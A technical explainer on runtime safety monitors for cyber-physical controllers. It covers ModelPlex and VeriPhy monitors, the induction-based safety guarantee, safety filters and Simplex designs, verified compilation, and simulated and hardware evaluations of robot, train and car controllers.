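Suppose the robot starts 6 cm from the obstacle, drives at 25 cm/s, and reads its sensor after 0.20 seconds. The model predicts a remaining distance of 6 − 25 · 0.20 = 1.0 cm, and the monitor requires only 25 · 0.02 = 0.5 cm.

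| Measured distance | Average speed it implies | Exact equation | Plant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cm | 25 cm/s | true | true |
| 0.8 cm | 26 cm/s | false | true |
| 0.3 cm | 28.5 cm/s | false | false |

At 0.8 centimetres the robot has gone slightly too fast, but not fast enough to matter for the proof. At 0.3 centimetres it has clearly exceeded its top speed, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the robot hasn't touched anything yet.

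The monitor accepts every motion that follows the model exactly, since the safety proof showed that all such motions satisfy the bound. The slack between prediction and bound is d − v·T, which is half a centimetre here but grows with the distance. If the robot starts 50 centimetres from the wall, the model predicts a distance of 45 centimetres after 0.20 seconds, but the monitor would accept a reading of 1 centimetre. This doesn't endanger the robot, since the next control cycle starts from the new reading and allows only stopping. But it means that far from the wall, the model can be badly wrong without the plant monitor raising an alarm, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that the model describes the robot well.

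A developer who wants a stricter check can put a tolerance into the model. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a water tank by letting the real inflow differ from the commanded inflow by up to a known bound. The monitor then accepts a measurement if some constant deviation within the bound could have produced it. For the robot, a tolerance of 5% on the speed would allow readings between 0.75 and 1.25 centimetres in the first example, and between 44.75 and 45.25 in the second. The controller would then have to leave 5% more room, 5.775 centimetres at full speed instead of 5.5.

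Mitsch and Platzer also simulated the water tank to show why a system needs to check both the decision and the motion. The controller ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds it chose an inflow that would have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor replaced it with the fallback, which drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the tank received a small extra inflow that was not in the model. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's decision was fine. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow. With the model monitor alone, the system would have carried out the bad decision made at 4 seconds and detected it one cycle later.

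### Predicting the next cycle

An alarm after the motion is no help if the accident happens during the motion. If the robot drives at 32 cm/s instead of the commanded 25, it covers 6.4 centimetres in 0.20 seconds and hits an obstacle 6 centimetres away before the plant monitor runs for the first time. No monitor that only reads sensors at intervals can rule this out, because the system might do anything between two readings. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a bound on how far the real motion deviates from the model, and derive a prediction monitor that checks each decision against the worst case within that bound:

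```
⟨ctrl⟩ ( x = x⁺  ∧  Q  ∧  [disturbed plant] Inv )
```

Here x stands for all the variables, Q for the side condition of the plant, and Inv for the invariant. The formula uses both operators of dL to require that some run of the controller leads to the proposed action and that, after that action, all runs of the disturbed plant lasting up to T preserve the invariant. This adds a requirement to the controller monitor, so it is another strengthening step.

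For the corridor robot, suppose the gap can shrink up to 5 cm/s faster than commanded. The extra requirement becomes d ≥ T·(v⁺ + 5). At full speed this is 6.6 cm, so a robot 6 cm away may now drive at only about 22 cm/s instead of 25. Below 1.1 cm no action passes, not even stopping, because the obstacle might move slowly towards the robot. A developer who expects such disturbances all the time should therefore include them in the model and prove the fallback safe against them. VeriPhy uses only the controller monitor and the plant monitor.

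### How large the monitors are

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for five models: the water tank, a car with adaptive cruise control, a car that obeys changing speed limits, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, and a train under the European Train Control System. They used two programs. The older one split the proof into many branches, which repeated the same conditions, and then simplified the result with Mathematica. The newer one, in KeYmaera X, rewrites the formula in place. The table shows the controller monitors for the four models on which they tried both programs. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the formula.

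| Model | Size, older program | Size, KeYmaera X | Proof steps, KeYmaera X | Time, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 157 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 759 | 3.3 s |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 6,425 | 23.4 s |
| Speed limit | 2,452 | 163 | 7,312 | 2.1 s |

KeYmaera X needed no manual steps for any of them. A small processor can evaluate even its longest formula in well under a millisecond. The older program was also fast at first, but nobody had verified Mathematica's simplifications, so it had to check every finished monitor again. This second check took more than 1,000 seconds for cruise control and the ground robot.

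Monitors that include the physics are larger. For the speed-limit car, the older program's model monitor had 19,850 operators. KeYmaera X produced a model monitor only for the water tank, with 58 operators, because in 2016 it could not yet handle the differential equations of the other models or any disturbed plant. The study's only prediction monitor, also for the water tank, has 43 operators, and a person had to help the older program with 31 of the 135 steps. There is therefore good evidence that controller monitors can be derived effortlessly, but little evidence that prediction monitors can.

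### Other sources of monitors

Control engineers have several other ways to decide which actions are safe, and they usually call the result a safety filter. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), such filters do not depend on the control policy, and their central concept is the invariant set. The methods differ in how they find that set.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it directly. Let ℓ be a number that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the wall. Each state then gets the value

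```
W(state)  =  the largest, over all ways of steering,
             of the smallest ℓ along the way
```

If W is positive, some choice of control inputs avoids the unsafe states. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines this value for a finite time horizon. The method can also find the largest invariant set, as *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes, but it scales poorly with the number of state variables because it stores W on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a train described by its position and speed needs 10,000 values, and a system with six variables needs a trillion.

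A control barrier function does not need the grid. It is a formula h that is nonnegative on an invariant set, together with a condition on actions that keeps h nonnegative. For the train, h can be the room left after braking, e − p − v²/(2B). The guard in the train model checks that this quantity will not be negative after one more cycle, so this method is the most similar to the dL approach. Finding h is difficult. Engineers rely on their knowledge of the system or on numerical optimisation, and the invariant set they get may be smaller than the largest possible one.

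Maderbacher and colleagues instead compute which states the system can reach under the fallback. They start from a whole set of states at once and continue until no new states appear. If none of the reached states is unsafe, the fallback will keep the system safe forever from any state in the starting set. They tried this with a simulated racing car on two Formula 1 circuits. Because the first computation certifies too few states, the program tries to extend the certified region while the car drives, each time covering a neighbourhood of the new state. With a small neighbourhood, the car needed 2,945 extensions in 15,000 cycles and switched to the fallback 123 times. Making the neighbourhood four times as wide reduced the extensions to 803 but increased the switches to 268, because more of the attempted proofs failed.

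A shield can also come from a finite abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats the abstraction as a game between the controller and its environment, and allows every action after which the controller can still win. The shield therefore interferes as little as possible, but its guarantee is only as good as the abstraction. For a physical system, the usual abstraction is again a grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that making the grid finer quickly becomes infeasible, and that some systems have no usable grid without a change of coordinates. The definition in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) also requires a finite set of actions, so the robot could choose between 0, 5 and 10 cm/s, for example, but not any speed in between.

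Even with a grid, we must compute which cells the system can reach from each cell. This is intractable for many nonlinear systems, so *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the answer by simulating the motion from selected points in each cell. The approximation could miss a dangerous motion that starts between those points, which cannot happen with a formula from a dL proof.

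All of these methods do most of their analysis before the system runs. Two others leave more of it to run time. Predictive safety filters plan a safe trajectory over a limited horizon in every cycle, so they don't need a large safe set in advance. Some Simplex designs do without a verified fallback, an approach that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a separate school of thought. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The untrusted controller proposes a command, and a second controller, also unverified, adds further commands that should bring the system to safety, such as pulling over and stopping. A verified checker simulates the whole sequence, or computes all its possible outcomes if there are disturbances. If the system would stay safe with the last command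 repeated forever, the checker stores the sequence and the system carries out the first command. Otherwise the system continues with the sequence stored earlier.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the system starts with a safe sequence and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. If the checker runs out of time, the system also follows the stored sequence. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of them collided without the checker, but all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart when it was used. This approach requires a demanding computation in every cycle, whereas a ModelPlex monitor only evaluates a formula.

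| Method | What it establishes | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | the action and the motion fit a model with a safety proof | any number of cycles | someone has to write the model and prove it |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | some way of steering avoids danger | a chosen horizon, or unlimited for an invariant set | memory grows exponentially with the number of variables |
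| Control barrier function | the allowed actions keep the system in a safe set | unlimited | finding the function |
| Reachability of the fallback | the fallback is safe from the certified states | unlimited if the computation closes | for the racing car, 20 minutes in advance, then 10 ms per check and up to a second per extension |
| Shield from a grid | the allowed actions are safe in the abstraction | unlimited | number of cells, finite list of actions |
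| Black-Box Simplex | the stored commands are safe | unlimited | simulation or reachability analysis in every cycle |

Each of these guarantees depends on a model of the plant, and the methods differ in whether they check that model. *MoULDyS* (2024), which presents a tool for monitoring systems with uncertain dynamics, assumes that its model covers everything the real system can do, and contrasts this with ModelPlex, which checks the fit at run time. Mitsch and Platzer draw the same contrast between ModelPlex and earlier Simplex designs. They also note that another verification technique could supply the safety proof, so a developer who prefers reachability analysis could still write the model in dL and derive the monitors from it.

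## What is guaranteed while no monitor is violated

A robot may run for thousands of control cycles, but each monitor checks only one. The safety theorem extends these single checks to the whole run. It has three conditions:

1. The developer has proved the model safe using an invariant. With Start for the starting condition, Inv for the invariant and Safe for the safety condition, this means that the three formulas below are true in every state.
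2. Start is true in the first state that the system measures.
3. In every cycle since then, the action that the system carried out satisfied the controller monitor, and the motion that followed satisfied the plant monitor.

```
Start → Inv        Inv → [ctrl; plant] Inv        Inv → Safe
```

Under these conditions, Inv is true in the latest measured state, so that state is safe.

None of the conditions mentions the untrusted controller. To make this precise, Bohrer and colleagues write the whole monitored loop as a dL program, which they call a sandbox. For the corridor robot, it looks roughly like this:

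```
sandbox  =  ( v⁺ := *;  t⁺ := *;  d⁺ := d;
              ( ?ctrlMon  ∪  (v⁺ := 0;  t⁺ := 0) );
              v := v⁺;  t := t⁺;
              d⁺ := *;  t⁺ := *;
              ?plantMon;
              d := d⁺;  t := t⁺ )*
```

The top line stands for the untrusted controller. Since the speed v⁺ can take any value at all, a proof about this program covers a neural network as well as a random number generator. The next line accepts the proposal if it satisfies the controller monitor, or uses the fallback. After the robot acts, `d⁺ := *` stands for the physical world, which can also do anything. VeriPhy then proves

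```
Start  →  [sandbox] Safe
```

In this formula, if the controller monitor fails, the run continues with the fallback. The plant monitor has no alternative branch, and dL discards any run that fails a test, so the theorem doesn't apply to a run once the plant monitor has failed.

### The proof by induction

Inv is true in the first state because Start is true there and implies Inv. It remains to show that if Inv is true before a cycle and both monitors are satisfied, Inv is true afterward.

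For the corridor robot, Inv is d ≥ 0. The controller monitor only accepts speeds from 0 to V, so v ≥ 0. The plant monitor requires t⁺ ≤ T and d⁺ ≥ v·(T − t⁺). Since v and T − t⁺ are both nonnegative, d⁺ ≥ 0.

The same argument applies to other models. The controller monitor ensures that the model allows the action. The plant monitor ensures that the motion stayed within the bounds used in the safety proof, which showed that such motion preserves the invariant Inv. By induction, Inv is true after any number of cycles.

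Mitsch and Platzer prove a version for their exact motion check, where the induction hypothesis is instead that some run of the model leads from the first state to the state after n cycles. If the monitor accepts the next cycle, the model has a run for that cycle too. Joining the two gives a single run from the first state to the state after n + 1 cycles, and the safety proof covers this run because it covers every run of the model.

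This version guarantees more about the real system, because anything the developer has proved about all runs of the model also holds for the real run. With VeriPhy's looser plant monitor, only the invariant and its consequences carry over. In the corridor model, for example, the distance to the obstacle never grows, because the robot cannot reverse and the obstacle stands still. In one experiment, Bohrer and colleagues moved the obstacle away and the robot followed it. The plant monitor accepts this because extra distance is harmless, but the distance grew, so that property of the model did not hold for the real run.

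Quantities such as T and V must keep their values during the run, because the model treats them as constants. Mitsch and Platzer show that a developer can add them to the monitor, which is then violated if they change. Quantities that are not in the model, such as the temperature of the water in their example tank, may change.

### The moments between readings

The theorem covers the moments when the system reads its sensors. To say anything about the next cycle, we must also assume that the plant will move as the model predicts. The invariant then holds throughout the cycle, because the proof covers every duration up to T.

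Without this assumption, an unsafe event between two readings could go undetected. For example, a surge could make the tank overflow, but neither monitor would be violated if the water level was back at the predicted value two seconds later.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) partly closes this gap with an enforcer that can act between readings. In the paper's example, a car's cruise control makes one decision per second. The enforcer uses the latest reading to calculate when the car would get too close to the car ahead for its current driving mode, and at 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down. But this calculation also relies on a model, so the enforcer cannot respond to an unexpected event before the next reading.

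### Four cases

Each cycle has one of four outcomes:

| Controller monitor | Plant monitor | Action carried out | After the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | satisfied | the untrusted controller's | the state is provably safe |
| violated | satisfied | the fallback | the state is provably safe |
| satisfied | violated | the untrusted controller's | braking as a best effort |
| violated | violated | the fallback | braking as a best effort |

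If both monitors are satisfied, the guarantee covers the untrusted controller's own action, even if it looks reckless. Bohrer and colleagues simulated a fault in which the controller, from about 50 centimetres away, kept commanding full speed towards the obstacle. The monitor accepted these commands until just before they would have become unsafe.

If only the controller monitor is violated, the fallback replaces the action and the guarantee continues. This requires a proof that the fallback itself always satisfies the controller monitor:

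```
Inv  →  [fallback] ctrlMon
```

The induction shows that Inv holds in every cycle, so the fallback is always available. Condition 3 still holds because it concerns the action the system carried out, not the one the controller proposed. Even if the controller proposes nonsense in every cycle, the robot remains safe, though it stays parked.

In the experiments, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. In the model, the robot stops instantly. Bohrer and colleagues had expected this difference and built a margin of about 2.5 centimetres into the measured distance.

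If the plant monitor is violated, the system can still brake, but the proof that braking works relies on the model's physics. For example, if the brakes are failing, the fallback depends on those same brakes.

Bohrer and colleagues also simulated large sensor errors and obstacles that move towards the robot. The monitors detected both and triggered braking. According to the study's text, this kept the robot safe in simulation, but the plot's caption describes the runs with plant violations as collisions caused by the environment. Either way, we cannot tell from a few simulated runs how often braking succeeds.

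A prediction monitor checks each action in advance against a bounded disturbance. If this monitor was satisfied and the disturbance stayed within the bound, the state is still safe when the plant monitor is violated and the system begins to brake. The original proof no longer covers what follows.

When both monitors are violated in the same cycle, the controller cannot have caused the unexpected motion, because its action never reached the motors.

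A controller can violate the plant monitor by taking too long, even if every speed it proposes is fine. The real robot's control cycles took 180 to 220 milliseconds, and the limit T was 220, so an extra 50 milliseconds of computation can push a cycle past it.

A controller that never returns a result is worse, because VeriPhy's program waits for that result before continuing. Neither monitor would run, and the robot would continue at its last speed. A developer can avoid this by running the controller as a separate process and using the fallback if no proposal arrives in time.

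These guarantees assume that the monitors run while the system is operating. Ishii instead applied the monitoring conditions to recordings of simulated drives with Autoware. A recording that satisfies the conditions shows that the drive fitted the verified model, but the result doesn't cover the next drive, and a violation found in a recording is found too late to trigger a fallback.

### Resuming after an alarm

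Once the plant monitor has failed, condition 3 stays false for the rest of that run. The guarantee can resume only in a new run that begins in the current state. The system must therefore check that Start is true in that state, or at least Inv, which is enough for the induction.

After a plant violation, VeriPhy's program exits the loop and hands control to the developer's unverified recovery code. If the developer restarts the monitored program, it first checks Start.

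After a monitor violation, the system may still be unsafe even if no monitor is violated again. Suppose the train from the earlier sections has been sliding on slippery rails. The rails are now dry, but the train is moving at 10 m/s with 40 metres left, and it needs 50 metres to stop. The controller monitor accepts full braking in every state. If the train then brakes exactly as the model predicts, its motion also passes an exact check. No monitor is violated in any later cycle, yet the train runs 10 metres past the point where it must stop. Checking the invariant, v²/(2B) ≤ e − p, would have revealed the problem at once.

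The corridor robot doesn't have this problem, because its two monitors together imply d ≥ 0 whatever the previous state was. A single cycle that satisfies both monitors therefore restores the invariant.

But the cause of the alarm may still be there. If the robot's motors run at 28.5 cm/s when the controller asks for 25, the robot may raise an alarm and stop with 0.3 centimetres to spare. Start is still true, so the program can resume. The next time the robot is 5.5 centimetres from an obstacle, the monitor will let it drive, and it can cover almost 6.3 centimetres before the controller runs again. Before resuming, the developer also has to find out why the alarm occurred and confirm that the model still describes the motors.

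In the waypoint-following simulations by Bohrer and colleagues, the car braked after plant violations and then returned to normal control, without any safety violation. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### From real numbers to machine code

The monitors are formulas over real numbers, and a computer cannot store most real numbers exactly. A compiler could also translate a correct formula into incorrect machine code. VeriPhy therefore continues the proof down to the machine code:

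| Level | What the proof shows | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model in dL | every run is safe | KeYmaera X |
| Monitored loop in dL | every run is safe, whatever the controller proposes | KeYmaera X |
| The loop with machine intervals | every run matches a run with real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| CakeML program | every run matches a run with intervals, up to a plant violation | HOL4 |
| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | it behaves like the CakeML program unless memory runs out | HOL4 |

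Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 are general-purpose theorem provers, and CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler. VeriPhy needs several provers because KeYmaera X can be used to prove properties of differential equations but not of machine code.

Like ModelPlex, VeriPhy represents each real number as an interval, but it uses 32-bit integers for the two ends. Calculations round the lower end down and the upper end up. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the comparison "distance is at least 5.5 centimetres" is unknown.

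Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives "true" for a formula, the formula is also true for the real numbers. They prove nothing about "unknown", so an unknown result must count as a violation. In the controller monitor, it triggers the fallback. The monitored loop may use the fallback at any time, so triggering it cannot make the loop unsafe. In the plant monitor, an unknown result raises an alarm.

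The developer has to choose units that suit the integers. The robot measures speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres. Driving then requires a distance of at least 250 · 220 = 55,000 micrometres, and even the longest distance in the experiments, 750,000 micrometres, fits easily into 32 bits.

For a fast train travelling at 50 m/s, the square of the speed in millimetres per second is 2.5 billion, which exceeds the limit of about 2.1 billion. VeriPhy treats a result that is too large as infinite, so the comparison with the remaining distance would not be definitely true and the train would brake. A poor choice of units therefore reduces performance without making the train unsafe.

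The link between KeYmaera X and Isabelle/HOL could contain a mistake, so KeYmaera X exports its proofs and a separate program rechecks them. The proofs for the systems in the study have about 200,000 steps. Bohrer and colleagues verified the checking method in Isabelle/HOL. Running it there would have taken days, so they turned it into an executable program, which rechecks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

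The finished program can end in four ways. If Start is false, it exits before taking any action. If someone tells it to stop, the last state is provably safe. If the plant monitor fails, it raises an alarm. If it runs out of memory, it exits, and the theorem doesn't cover what the motors do after that. A robot might continue at its last speed, so it would be sensible to add a separate timer that cuts the power when commands stop arriving.

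Bohrer and colleagues have used this chain for the corridor robot, a train safety controller, a vehicle with controlled acceleration and the waypoint-following car. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, later work was built on constructive hybrid games instead, to make execution more robust and support more kinds of models.

### A cheaper way to verify monitor code

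Building a verified compiler like CakeML's takes several people several years. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a less laborious approach for Copilot, a language in which NASA engineers write monitors. Copilot translates each monitor into C. CopilotVerifier checks each translation instead of verifying the translator. It tries to prove that the C program raises the same alarms as the original monitor at every step.

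The team built this tool in just under a year, and it found several bugs in Copilot. One was in the function for the sign of a number, which returned 1 for zero in C instead of 0. NASA used the tool for monitors on drones at its Langley Research Center. These monitors warn of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

CopilotVerifier's guarantee is weaker than VeriPhy's. By default, it shows that the C program applies the same floating-point operations in the same order as the Copilot monitor, but not that the rounded result agrees with the result in real arithmetic. The guarantee also relies on Clang, an ordinary C compiler, and on the alarm functions that users write themselves.

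Scott and colleagues also distinguish verifying a monitor, which means showing that the code implements the formula, from validating it, which means showing that the formula enforces what the engineers intended. CopilotVerifier only does verification. With ModelPlex, the safety proof covers much of the validation, but a person still has to decide whether the model contains the right hazards.

### What VeriPhy still takes on trust

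Even with all these proofs, VeriPhy relies on several parts that nobody has verified:

| Part | Assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor and its driver | the reading equals the true distance | possibly no monitor is violated |
| Motor driver | the motors receive the chosen speed | the plant monitor may detect it, but only after the motion |
| Clock | it measures the real duration of a cycle | a late cycle can look punctual |
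| Memory isolation | the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory | the controller could overwrite the measured distance |
| Arithmetic solver | every inequality it accepted is true | the safety proof could be wrong |
| Cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 | they accept only correct proofs | a proof in the chain could be wrong |

To connect some of the tools, Bohrer and colleagues also translated definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand and wrote an unverified program to read the exported proofs.

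Some of these assumptions are more worrying than others. The cores of the two provers have about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and a wrong safety proof would have to pass both KeYmaera X and the checker from Isabelle/HOL. The arithmetic solver is a greater concern because both provers rely on it for inequalities. Some solvers can produce proofs of their answers, but making these solvers fast enough for such inequalities was still an open problem in 2018.

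The sensor is the weakest part of the list. The robot's laser could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and the monitor lets the robot drive at any reading of at least 5.5 centimetres. The interval arithmetic doesn't account for this error, because the program treats every reading as exact. Bohrer and colleagues point out that wider intervals could represent it. A reading of 7 centimetres would then mean a distance between 4 and 10 centimetres, so the robot would have to stop, and it could drive only at readings of at least 8.5 centimetres. In the experiments, they left a safety margin of about 3 centimetres instead.

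A frozen sensor is worse than an inaccurate one. If it always reports 75 centimetres, the controller monitor allows full speed. The plant monitor also passes, because it fails only when the obstacle is too close. The robot then drives into the wall without violating either monitor. A two-sided check with a tolerance would detect this after one cycle, since the distance should have fallen to about 70 centimetres.

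Timing depends on both the untrusted controller and the program around it. CakeML programs occasionally pause to free unused memory, and a long pause could make a cycle late. VeriPhy frees memory after every cycle, which makes the cycles more predictable. The plant monitor detects a late cycle as long as the clock is accurate and the program is still running.

### Performance and missing hazards

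A system with no violations can still perform badly, because the monitors check only what the model contains. A train that speeds up and slows down every few seconds satisfies both monitors.

The guarantee also does not cover hazards missing from the model. The corridor model includes the distance to one obstacle, straight ahead. A robot that satisfies its monitors could still fall down a staircase or hit a chair outside the laser's 25-degree field of view.

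For the waypoint-following car, "safe" has an even narrower meaning. The safety theorem of Bohrer and colleagues is

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ Inv
   →  [(ctrl; plant)*] ( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε  →  vl ≤ v ≤ vh )
```

As before, (x, y) is the waypoint's position as seen from the car, so ‖(x, y)‖ is its distance from the car. Whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is between the speed bounds vl and vh. The invariant also keeps the car close to the planned arc.

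Neither condition covers obstacles. If the planner puts a waypoint behind a wall, the car can drive into the wall while satisfying both monitors. Bohrer and colleagues deliberately left obstacles out because a theorem about collisions needs assumptions about their number and movement. With waypoints, someone else has to ensure that the planned path is free of obstacles and wide enough for the tolerance.

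### Liveness for waypoint following

A car that never reaches a waypoint trivially satisfies the condition on its speed there. Bohrer and colleagues therefore also prove a liveness theorem:

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ Inv
   →  [(ctrl; plant)*] ( v > 0 ∧ x > 0
         →  ⟨(accel; plant)*⟩ ( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε  ∧  vl ≤ v ≤ vh ) )
```

Here `accel` is the part of the controller that picks the acceleration, so the waypoint and the curvature of the path stay fixed. If the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations takes the car to the waypoint at a permitted speed, however long it has been driving.

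The proof constructs such a sequence. A car that is too slow accelerates at A until it reaches vl, and a car that is too fast brakes at B until it reaches vh. From then on, the car holds its speed. To show that it arrives, the proof uses a progress function, a quantity that keeps falling until the car reaches its goal:

```
g  =  x² + y² − ε²
```

This is positive outside the goal region and negative inside it. With the equations of motion from the waypoint model, its rate of change is

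```
2x·v·(k·y − 1)  −  2y·v·k·x   =   −2·v·x
```

The terms with the curvature k cancel, leaving an expression that is negative exactly when v and x have the same sign. This is why the theorem requires the car to be moving and the waypoint to be ahead. The condition that keeps the car near its arc prevents it from driving past the waypoint without entering the goal region.

Liveness was harder to prove than safety. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and 53,883 automatic steps, while the liveness proof took 589 interactions and 225,607 steps.

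A monitored car is not guaranteed to reach its goal. The theorem uses the "some run" operator, so it shows only that the car can reach the goal under the monitor, given favourable accelerations and a favourable length for each cycle. The untrusted controller may never produce such a run. It could brake whenever the car gets going, and each action would be safe. In one of the simulated environments, a bang-bang controller failed to follow the long curves and never finished the course.

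The fallback can also brake the car to a standstill. The theorem then no longer applies because v is zero, even if the car could drive on. The developer therefore has to test how often a particular controller triggers the fallback and whether it reaches its goals.

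## Developing a hand-written controller against the monitors

The developer runs the controller in simulation with the monitors on and logs every violation to find out how often the controller stays inside the envelope. They then work out the cause of each violation, change the controller and run it again.

### Finding a bug in the log

In this example, the train from the earlier sections has T = 1 second and B = 1 m/s². An engineer might write a controller that holds 10 m/s until less than 55 metres remain and then brakes fully. The train needs 50 metres to stop from that speed, so this seems to leave 5 metres to spare.

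The margin is the distance left minus the distance the train needs for the coming cycle and for braking afterwards. One simulated run might produce this log:

| Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Margin (m) | Controller monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 8 | satisfied |
| 58 | 10 | 0 | 60 | −2 | violated |
| 48 | 10 | −1 | 50 | −2 | satisfied |

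The train will overrun by 2 metres. The margin is still negative in the last row, but the monitor accepts full braking in every state, so the only violation in the log is the decision that caused the overrun.

If the readings fall at 64 and 54 metres instead, the train stops in time and the log stays empty. Across many runs from different starting positions, every violation happens while the train is coasting with between 55 and 60 metres left, and no margin is worse than −5 metres. The engineer had allowed 5 metres for travel during the current cycle, but the train covers 10. Raising the threshold to 60 metres removes all the violations.

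The log should also record which part of the monitor's formula failed. *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (Franchetti, Low and colleagues) derives a monitor for a robot that avoids moving obstacles. One part checks that the obstacle is no faster than the model assumes, and another checks that the robot has enough distance to accelerate. If the distance check fails, the controller is too aggressive, but if the speed check fails, changing the controller won't make it pass.

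*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) presents two ways to analyze long logs. The first splits a log into segments and matches each to a part of the specification, so the developer can see which part of the task needs more work. The second looks for the smallest change to a faulty log that would make it satisfy the specification. Schirmer tried both on a drone landing on a ship.

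### The monitor as a test oracle

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed. The obvious oracle for the train checks whether it overruns its stopping point. In the run above, the train does so at 2 m/s, nine seconds after the bad decision. The engineer would then have to trace the failure back through eight seconds of correct braking to find that decision.

A test that checks only whether the train passes its stopping point can also miss the bug. If the network clears more track during those nine seconds, the train never passes that point and the test succeeds. The monitor reports the decision to coast in either case, because it checks the decision against what was known at the time.

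Monitoring will almost always take less time than the simulation. The distance check of Franchetti and colleagues takes about 100 cycles on a 3.6 GHz processor, so a single core could check roughly 36 million decisions per second.

But the monitor can also reject safe decisions, such as the corridor robot's decision to creep forward when it is 0.9 metres from the wall. If the log contains many such rejections, the developer should relax the model and prove it again instead of making the controller more conservative.

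### A robot with a planted fault

An empty log may mean that the controller is good, or that someone connected the monitor to the wrong signal. A developer can tell which by planting a fault and checking whether the monitor detects it.

Bohrer and colleagues developed two hand-written controllers against the monitors for their corridor robot, a GoPiGo3 built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The robot started at rest, 75 centimetres from an obstacle, and drove straight towards it at a set speed of 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Controller A keeps the set speed while this is safe and then stops. Controller B starts at the set speed but jumps to full speed near the obstacle.

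Controller A did not violate the controller monitor. Controller B did, in the run where the fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres. The monitor forbids driving below 5.5 centimetres, but it runs only once per cycle, and at full speed the robot covers 4.5 to 5.5 centimetres in one cycle. The monitor's first reading below the limit can therefore be well below it.

The two controllers test whether the oracle misses faults and whether it raises alarms about correct behaviour. Bohrer and colleagues also moved the obstacle towards the real robot, which stopped before reaching it. They report that the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms, but they do not give the number of alarms or runs. The experiment shows that the monitor works on real hardware, but it provides little evidence of how often a realistic controller would violate the monitor.

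### Five drivers on three courses

The waypoint-following study does give violation rates. Bohrer and colleagues used AirSim, a driving simulator with its own detailed physics, and wrote about 1,100 lines of C++ for the plans and controllers. Each plan is a series of up to about 80 straight lines and arcs. They set the tolerance ε to 1 metre, small enough to stress the controllers.

Most of the manual steps in the safety and liveness proofs only simplified formulas for the automatic prover, and the insight was in choosing the invariants and progress functions. The team had to do this work only once, because the same proofs apply to every driver and course in the experiment. The finished proof scripts run in 23 and 73 seconds.

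The bang-bang controller steers either hard left or hard right. The team ran the PD controller at three speed settings, of which PD1 was the slowest. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The Rect course has medium turns, Turns has tight ones, and Clover has wide curves that the car takes at high speed.

| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller violations | Plant violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
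| Rect | bang-bang | 4.3 | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Rect | PD1 | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Rect | PD2 | 7.16 | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Rect | PD3 | 12.6 | 0.19% | 14% |
| Rect | human | 9.92 | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Turns | bang-bang | 3.78 | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Turns | PD1 | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Turns | PD2 | 4.43 | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Turns | PD3 | 4.69 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Turns | human | 9.66 | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Clover | bang-bang | did not finish | – | – |
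| Clover | PD1 | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Clover | PD2 | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Clover | PD3 | 29.5 | 0.19% | 66% |
| Clover | human | 28.9 | 0.29% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues call these figures "monitor failure rates" but never define what they count. The most plausible reading is the share of control cycles in which the formula failed. This fits the paper's description of compliance for a majority "of the time". It also fits the rates of 0.1% in the table, which require at least several hundred counted items. The figures can hardly be shares of runs or of path segments. A plan has at most about 80 segments, so a single bad one would already be more than 1%.

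On this reading, the controllers' decisions were nearly always acceptable. Only PD3 and the human drivers on the tight turns had failure rates well above 1%. The plant monitor failed far more often, which Bohrer and colleagues attribute to their model being simpler than AirSim's physics.

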